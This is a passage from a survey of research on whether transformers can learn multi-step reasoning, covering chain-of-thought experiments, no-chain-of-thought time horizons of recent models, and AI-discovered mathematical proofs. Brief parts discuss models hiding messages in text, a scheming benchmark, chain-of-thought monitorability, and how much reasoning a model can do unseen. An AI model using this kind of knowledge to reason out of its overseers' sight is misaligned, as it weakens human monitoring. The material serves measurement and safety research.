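- On parity, ordinary notes gave the running parity after every bit, and the models failed on longer strings. In the new format the model wrote a note only when the parity changed, so it could tell when to stop by comparing the number of notes with the number of 1s. These models generalized to twice the training length.
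- On Boolean formulas, such as "(not true) and false", signposts on every part of the formula markedly improved accuracy on longer formulas.
- On the permutation task, which is the cup problem with five objects and a list of swaps, signposts let the models generalize to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps. Adding records of changes improved the results further.

A version of the permutation task with only two kinds of object helped separate the two obstacles. Signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes, but the models made more mistakes updating the contents as the lists grew longer. Records of changes kept those mistakes rare too.

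The results depended on favorable choices of runs and training settings. The researchers reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on lengths beyond the training range, so the results show what training can achieve more than what it usually achieves. For the permutations, they used 7 million examples and gave important tokens up to seven times the normal weight in the loss. When they raised the training length to 50, parity and Boolean formulas behaved much as before, but on permutations only one run with both devices generalized. They suspect that these models needed more training. The theory doesn't cover that possibility, because it assumes an idealized learner that always finds a perfect fit.

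They also tried the formats on three pretrained models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each prompt contained five solved examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. The test problems were formulas and permutations of length 10 to 30, with 100 problems per length. Signposts generally helped, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

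In another test, the models read a short program that assigned values to variables and had to give the final values of some of them without intermediate steps. All three did much better when comments recorded each change, for example "node_b: 1 -> 0". But the comments also repeat the new value, so part of the gain may come from the answer appearing twice. These models are well behind current ones, so the experiment is better evidence that format matters than of the limits of today's models.

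### Positive results under other assumptions

Jiang and colleagues reached learnable Turing completeness in a different way. They kept a fixed alphabet but gave the model a special position encoding that marks, for each position, the earlier positions corresponding to a 1 in part of its binary position number. The same encoding works for every Turing machine. The model first writes filler tokens until the length of the text encodes the input, and then simulates a counter machine. This is extremely slow in theory, since an input of 20 symbols needs more than two million tokens before the simulation starts.

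In their experiments, transformers learned to recognize prime numbers and to check multiplications, divisions, powers and greatest common divisors. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols and the test inputs up to 300. When the numbers were written as runs of repeated letters, accuracy was at least 99.7% on every test. For binary numbers, accuracy was 100% with the special encoding. Without the encoding, it was between 64% and 95% within the training range and at most 0.4% on longer inputs.

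Both of these guarantees assume the idealized learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses gradient descent, for a one-layer transformer without position encodings. The input is a list of statements such as "b = g(a)", where the action g turns the value of a into the value of b. The model learns to write out the values one after another.

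How far the model generalizes to longer problems depends on the actions. On a wheel with six positions, exactly one turn leads from position 2 to position 5. When only one action fits like this, training on short problems is enough for problems of length d^c, where d is the longest length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With five cups, 24 of the 120 shuffles move the cup in place 1 to place 3. These alternatives act as distractors, so attention focuses less sharply on the relevant statement. The model then generalizes only to a constant multiple of the training length.

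Training the model on its own solutions overcomes this limit. At each stage it learns from its own notes on problems of the current length and can then solve problems twice as long. Ten doublings take it from length 1 to length 1,024. Huang and colleagues describe this as the first proof that gradient descent can train a fixed-depth transformer to solve NC1-complete problems, which lie outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, as is usually conjectured.

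It doesn't contradict the negative theorem, because every statement includes the names of its variables, and longer problems have more names. These names function much like signposts.

| Result | Learner | How the model finds its place | Guaranteed on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues, fixed alphabet | Idealized | Standard position encodings | Only problems in TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues, growing alphabet | Idealized | Signposts and records of changes | Every computable problem |
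| Jiang and colleagues | Idealized | Special position encoding | Every computable problem |
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient descent, one layer | A new name for every variable | Certain tracking tasks, including the cups |

A limit that depends on the alphabet and the format of the notes is a weak basis for general claims about transformers. Wei (2026) uses it in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* to argue that pure transformers can't learn structural generalization, the ability to apply the rules of a language to new combinations. A sentence like "either both true and false or true" is a Boolean formula in words, and evaluating such formulas is complete for NC1. The fixed-alphabet theorem therefore implies that no transformer of this kind learns to evaluate formulas of every depth, if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

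The argument depends on requiring a transformer to learn nesting of every depth. Wei defends this requirement by arguing that grammatical rules have no built-in limit and that one benchmark already tests nesting up to depth 12. But people rarely nest phrases more than five deep, and the theorem allows a transformer to learn depth 12, or even depth 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the scores Wei cites, in which transformers got 40.6% on unfamiliar structures and a system with built-in grammatical knowledge got 70.8%.

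### A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They said they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

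They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. This is a very weak requirement, so a proof that she can't meet it efficiently would be striking.

The proof relies on a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. Given example inputs with yes-or-no labels, the task is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had an efficient method, one could run it on these examples and test the program it finds. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise none does. Ingenia's method would solve an intractable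 problem, so it can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from any efficient process. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on some of these other examples. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn from every such process, which researchers have essentially known since the 1980s.

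Replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, illustrates the objection. The mathematics would be the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are NP-complete, although this one may belong to an easy special case.

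Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that examples of it are hard to learn from. But human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess, and a learner with suitable built-in preferences can exploit such structure. A repair could focus on a hard part of the data, such as messages that people encrypt with a secret key, but nobody can learn to predict those without the key, so this would hardly count against human-like AI. If people work through an algorithm on paper and the data include their steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity.

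Guerzhoy's reply removes the support for the claim that learning human-like AI is impossible, because the structure of the data decides whether learning is feasible, and the impossibility proof leaves that structure out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

### Sorting the sceptical arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert:

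1. No computer can produce human-level language, or perhaps none can. Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorems usually belong here.
2. A computer could do it in principle, but it would take, or might take, an infeasible amount of computation. Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out what is relevant in any situation is an example.
3. A feasible program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data.
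4. Language models can't represent such a program with any weights. The phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests this if it likens them to older models that only look at the last few words.
5. Producing human-level language isn't a computation at all, so the question rests on a category error.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be stronger claims. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, which language models lack. Large enough neural networks can very probably represent such a model, so the remaining dispute is whether training on text produces one.

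The finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy classifies critics' claims. If a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy counts this by default as a claim about learnability. This rule is reasonable, given how much transformers can express, but a different rule would produce a different count. The rule is useful because it shows what evidence to look for. Experiments on trained models can provide evidence about whether a model has learned how objects fall, but a theorem about TC0 can't settle that question.

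Guerzhoy also argues that anyone who thinks physical processes produced human language should hesitate to call producing such a system intractable, because that would mean either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to produce language only once, at one size. Evolution also had far more to work with than a collection of text.

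Some sceptics go beyond claims about learnability. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model people can build will capture. Even if that were right, it would not show that machines can't solve the problems people solve, since a calculator can add numbers without modelling a person doing addition.

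### What the idealized models leave out

The negative theorem by Abbe and colleagues concerns a transformer that starts from random weights and trains on one task. A large language model has already trained on a huge range of text, including worked solutions, proofs and programs, before it is given a new task. That text contains useful notes for many problems, and notes like these made the hard tasks learnable in the experiments. When developers later reward such a model for correct final answers, it doesn't have to learn note-taking from scratch. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether a model that has learned to work step by step on some tasks will do so on new ones.

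In other ways, the idealized learner has advantages over any real one. It sees every worked solution up to a given length and always finds the simplest transformer that fits them. There are more than a billion strings of 30 bits, and Kraus and colleagues trained on 2 million. Real training can therefore fail even when the theory guarantees success, as it did on long permutations. A task without that guarantee may still be learnable at the lengths people use.

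The guarantees contain no numbers either. Learning is guaranteed to work from some training length onward, but that length could be twenty or twenty million. The guarantees also require every token to be right. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would fail this standard, yet it would finish a 100-step solution without a mistake about 90% of the time. With a reliable way to check answers, it could try again when it failed.

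In nearly all of this work, researchers pick one problem, write down a procedure for it, and ask whether a transformer can learn to carry out that procedure on longer inputs. The biggest omission is that these theorems don't address whether training on many problems teaches a model to choose or devise a procedure for a new one, which is also a question about learnability.

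## Tests of large language models with and without intermediate steps

Experiments on large language models give some idea of what training on many kinds of problems achieves. The experiments most closely related to the theorems vary the number of intermediate steps allowed or the length of the problem and measure how accuracy changes.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any intermediate steps before the answer.

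To compare such different benchmarks, the researchers used human working time, meaning how long a person with pen, paper and a calculator takes over a question. Some benchmarks came with measured times. For others the researchers timed a small number of people, and for the rest they asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 for estimates, after showing it examples of human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

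P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the probability that the model solves a question that takes a person time t, and b determines how steeply P(t) falls as t increases. P(t) is one half when t = h, so h is the model's no-chain-of-thought time horizon.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had used the same method on software tasks that models do with a chain of thought, and found a doubling time of 182 days, which means fourfold growth per year instead of roughly twofold. Ward and colleagues report that the trends separate after GPT-4 and attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning that models write out. This is plausible, but 182 days lies inside the interval for the slower trend and the two series use different tasks, so the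 true gap could be much smaller.

The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed in any of eight attempts, rather than by how long people took. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved about half of the questions that took o3-mini 1,500 tokens. So the number of steps a question takes depends on the model as well as the question.

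A three-minute horizon does not mean that GPT-5.5 fits three minutes of human reasoning into one pass, because the model may have memorized something that a person needs three minutes to work out. The benchmarks include some factual recall, and Ward and colleagues describe their headline number as a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. Human time is also a poor measure of serial depth. Long multiplication on paper is slow for a person, but a shallow circuit can do most of it in parallel.

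The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also imprecise, with an interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The doubling time is more robust, since it changes little when any single model is left out or when only the questions with measured human times are kept. The horizon estimates may also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and better prompts might improve their performance.

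### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to the study by Ward and colleagues, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks. When a model solves nearly all the questions, the fitted curve is almost flat, so the time horizon, where the curve would cross 50%, is largely guesswork. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of very long tasks, on which Astra was assumed to score zero, reduced it to 19 minutes, and leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave nine minutes. The paper gives 15 to 40 minutes as a best guess.

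The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the models only on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

Even if Astra's horizon is about 19 minutes, it is not reliable on all shorter questions. In that fit, b is about 0.55, so Astra fails about 22% of the questions that take a person a tenth of that time. Its horizon at 80% reliability is a minute and a half.

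The average also hides large differences between tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, GPT-5.5 scored 28% and Astra 92%. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic constraints. People often solve such puzzles by trying a number and backing up when it leads to a contradiction, which is hard to do in a single pass.

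Rohan Subramani wrote new questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The answer to one question is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the versions of the question differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
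| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each version requires one more fact before the model can work out the rest. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of these questions, so Astra's accuracy on the last version is much lower than a 30-minute horizon would suggest. The test is small, with 20 or 50 attempts per version, but the drop from 100% to 20% is too large to be chance.

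### Depth and room to compute

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means that it runs some of its layers more than once, as a looped transformer does. OpenAI said that it had limited the use of this technique. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

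The same article cites an estimate from experiments on open-weight models that the time horizon doubles with each 30% increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, enough to go from three minutes to 19. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate is uncertain, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 rather than GPT-5.5.

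There are possible explanations other than depth. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture help as well. Better training apparently lets a model make more use of the same number of layers.

Astra can also benefit from more parallel computation at the same depth. In one test, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model at least 500 extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The effect varies by task. Adding just ten numbers lowered its score on a benchmark about strategic scheming by 14 points.

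### When written steps help

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) tested three open-weight models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights, both with and without intermediate steps. For most benchmarks, the models had to answer directly within 32 tokens in one condition and could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering in the other.

On two mathematics benchmarks, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it added between 0 and 4.6 points. On code writing, it lowered the smallest model's score by 29 points and raised the other two models' scores by 9 and 23 points. But the models could use up to 256 tokens for code when answering without a chain of thought, so that test mostly compared writing a program immediately with explaining it first.

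A chain of thought helped most on problems with many steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the largest model solved 54% of the one-step problems without a chain of thought but only 7% of those with seven or more steps. With a chain of thought, it solved 98% and 93%. Only 14 problems had seven or more steps, but accuracy without a chain of thought had already fallen to 18% on problems with four to six steps. Memorized answers don't explain the pattern, since the gap remained when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers.

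The paper's theory is weaker than its data. Kurtulush takes the idea of a depth limit from the theorem of Chen and colleagues about chains of lookups, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply to prompts of any realistic length and uses it only to motivate the experiments.

The paper also calls the mathematics benchmarks P-complete and places MMLU and ARC-Challenge in TC0. These labels are heuristic and don't really fit, because a GSM8K problem takes only two to eight arithmetic steps. A circuit of fixed depth can carry out eight such steps, so no theorem about TC0 implies that a model must write them down.

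Kurtulush also wrongly claims that transformers provably cannot compute parity at any scale, and uses this to explain the ARC-Challenge results. Hahn's proof covers hard attention, and Chiang and Cholak's softmax transformer does compute parity. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't explain the results. If ARC-Challenge questions resembled parity, the models should have done badly, but they scored 82% to 95% without a chain of thought.

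The experiment therefore shows that written steps helped these three models with multi-step arithmetic, but it doesn't show that transformers in general need them. Problems with more steps also tend to have longer texts and more numbers, and a model does more computation when it writes a chain of thought. Newer models can do much of this arithmetic without writing intermediate steps. On GSM1k, a later set of problems in the style of GSM8K, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Astra scored 97% without a chain of thought.

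### How errors accumulate over a long task

Models that write out their steps can still make a mistake in one of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s gives

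H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5 and ln(s) is about −0.6931. At 99% accuracy per step, ln(p) is about −0.01005, and dividing ln(s) by ln(p) gives about 69 steps. At 99.9%, ln(p) is about −0.0010005, which gives about 693 steps. The model with 99.9% accuracy can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long as the model with 99%, although a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them.

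The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. The models had all the necessary facts and did not have to plan anything. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, always got the first step right, but within 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

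Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, then measured its accuracy at step 100. Accuracy fell as the share of incorrect answers rose. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that could reason before each answer did not have this problem, possibly because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than to produce the most likely continuation.

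In another version of the test, models received many words at once and had to give the total, with 80% accuracy as the criterion. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion weights, could not reliably add two numbers from the list. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 1,000. If any mistake makes the total wrong, a model that gets the total right 80% of the time after 1,000 steps makes only about one mistake in 4,500 steps.

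Sinha and colleagues link the models' failure to look up and add two numbers to theorems about the need for intermediate steps. The connection is loose, because adding a list of numbers is in TC0. A suitable transformer could look up all the numbers in parallel and add them in a single pass, so the failure reflects what those models had learned.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known test of longer problems is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which gave models four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and taking people across a river.

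On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on the hardest ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent this drop. The researchers concluded that reasoning models eventually ran into the same fundamental limits as ordinary models.

The Tower of Hanoi is a questionable test of reasoning, because its solution is easy to describe but long to carry out. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

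2^n − 1 moves

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves for five disks, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Some questions about the solution still have short answers. For example, you can work out which disk moves at any step by writing the move's number in binary and counting the zeros at the end. Move 700 is 1010111100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. A short program can print the whole list, but nobody can write out the trillion moves for 40 disks by hand, however well they understand the puzzle.

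If a model has a small, constant chance of a mistake at each move, its accuracy collapses even though it knows the method perfectly.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results this way. They point out that the models at first followed the correct plan for many moves, so the models must already have had it. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help.

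*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, raised other objections. One is that the complete list of moves may not fit in the model's output. At about ten tokens per move, the list needs about 10,000 tokens for ten disks and about 82,000 for thirteen. Apple allowed 64,000, so the limit explains failures with thirteen or more disks but not the failures with ten. When the reply's human author asked models for a program that prints the moves, rather than the list itself, they could solve much larger versions.

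The reply also found that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs of people can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet Apple counted these cases as failures. This serious error doesn't affect the smaller river puzzles, some of which are the best evidence for Apple's view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle that takes only 11. Errors that accumulate over a long solution can't easily explain that. The river puzzle requires a search for the right moves, while a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi. This difference supports the reply's point that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

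Later systems have gone far beyond the ten disks at which earlier models failed. GPT-5's thousand additions took about as many steps as the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks, though the task was somewhat different. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to complete all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy and prompted it separately for each move, showing it only the current position and the previous move. They also sampled several answers for each move and chose one by vote.

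Voting helps, according to the formula, because it makes mistakes rarer at each step. If a model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 99.97% of the time. This raises the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing without a mistake from 69 to about 2,300. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the final total helped only slightly, because each attempt could already contain many mistakes by then. Meyerson and colleagues corrected mistakes before the next move could depend on them. Their result shows that a model can carry out a known method for a million steps, but it doesn't show that a model can find the method itself.

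### Multiplication and unlikely answers

In the 2023 paper *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers of different lengths. It got 59% of the three-digit problems right but only 4% of the four-digit ones. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on multiplication, it did very well on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that transformers match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training instead of learning a general procedure.

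That isn't true of all transformers at these lengths, though it was a reasonable description of those models. A year later, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, to multiply two nine-digit numbers without intermediate steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers had failed beyond four digits. Deng and colleagues instead began with fully worked solutions and gradually removed the steps during training. The model was therefore capable of multiplying without intermediate steps, but whether it learned to do so depended on the order of its training.

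*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 does better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sequences of words but only 13% of the unlikely ones, even though the procedure is the same for both. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4's training, in which predicting likely text was the main goal.

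Reasoning greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy still depended on how likely the message was. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the cipher test in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, accuracy was 92% for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. Models that have to answer immediately still fail at ciphers. Subramani gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a different cipher with one solved example, and neither decoded the message in 20 attempts.

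No theorem about circuits explains the gap between likely and unlikely messages, because the computation is identical in both cases. Because of this gap, a benchmark of ordinary English sentences would have overestimated how well GPT-4 had learned the cipher.

### How far the tests match the theorems

The tests agree with the theorems about the general effect of intermediate steps. Models that can write and reread intermediate results do far better on tasks where one step depends on another, but gain little on questions that mostly require recall. The results on Subramani's questions are also consistent with the idea of serial depth, because accuracy falls as a question requires more facts that each depend on the one before.

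The test results match the theory less closely than they seem to, because models usually fail well before they reach the limits set by any theorem. An 80-layer transformer could in principle track five cups through about 262,000 shuffles in a single pass, but DeepSeek-V3 could not add two numbers from a list. Addition, multiplication and letter-shift ciphers are all in TC0, so models fail at them because of what they have learned or how reliably they carry it out. The format of the notes can matter too. Kraus and colleagues found that signposts improved pretrained models' results.

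Astra's progress does not contradict any of the theorems, because their limits apply only to inputs far longer than ordinary ones. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, experts on circuit complexity told the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving that limiting a model's depth would do little to restrict what it can do unseen unless the limit were very low.

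A closer test of the theorems would use pairs of tasks that take people equally long, one that can be split into parallel parts and one that must be done serially. If researchers lengthened both tasks and allowed no intermediate steps, the theorems suggest that the model would fail at the serial task first, provided it had practised both equally. The published time horizons can't show whether this happens, because they combine parallel and serial work into a single number of minutes.

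## What models in use have solved and failed to solve

Most of the tests described so far use problems that people have already solved. In 2026, language models settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. To judge capability from these results, we need to know how the models found the answers, how people checked them, and how many other problems the models failed to solve.

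### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n, because most points then have 12 neighbours at distance 1, reached by moving 5 steps along one axis, or 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other. With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for every fixed δ > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

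In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain matters only for enormous sets, since n^0.014 doesn't exceed 6 until n is above 10⁵⁵.

According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no program for searching through proof strategies. The company ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with an endless sequence of richer, increasingly complicated number systems.

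Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Arul Shankar reports that, in its chain of thought, the model tried a great many ideas quickly, mostly for building a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Thomas Bloom thinks people missed the construction because few of them both knew the relevant number theory and would seriously try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had worked on it together for as long as they spent on the model's solution, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

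*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a second check of the proof, which was translated into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The translation assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

### Three points with the same destination

The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches the space around a point. If it isn't zero there, nearby points go to different places. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one, so no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

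The counterexample fits on a few lines. With u = 1 + xy, the three coordinates of the destination are

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the others are just as easy to check.

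Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the determinant of such a map could have degree 18. It could then have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must vanish. (The post gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example.

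Mathematicians have since explained the counterexample more simply. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. Nearby pairs still have different products, because a small change to a pair doesn't swap roots between the two factors. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication, though it doesn't look like one. According to Tao, the conjecture remained open in two dimensions.

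Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture. The announcement credits the model with "work leading to the map", so it is unclear how much Alpöge guided it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map the same day with another proof checker, Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

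### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true limit to be 2. It can't be lower, because any method has to produce n² numbers.

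In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning that multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^(9/4) operations. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 5.6 million operations, compared with about 13 million under an earlier bound of n^2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a method published in October that reaches 9/4 and a 111-page paper published in November that presents a proof that no method can beat it. The November proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

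Several mathematicians have re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents it with an explicit algorithm. For the November result, OpenAI formalized the statement about the exponent in Lean. The Lean version excludes division, which the paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

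Less is known about how the models found these proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said in October that an unreleased model had produced 372 results on open problems, almost all with one agent and one prompt. The lower bound came seven weeks after that statement and may have needed more than one agent or prompt.

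### Why checkable answers help

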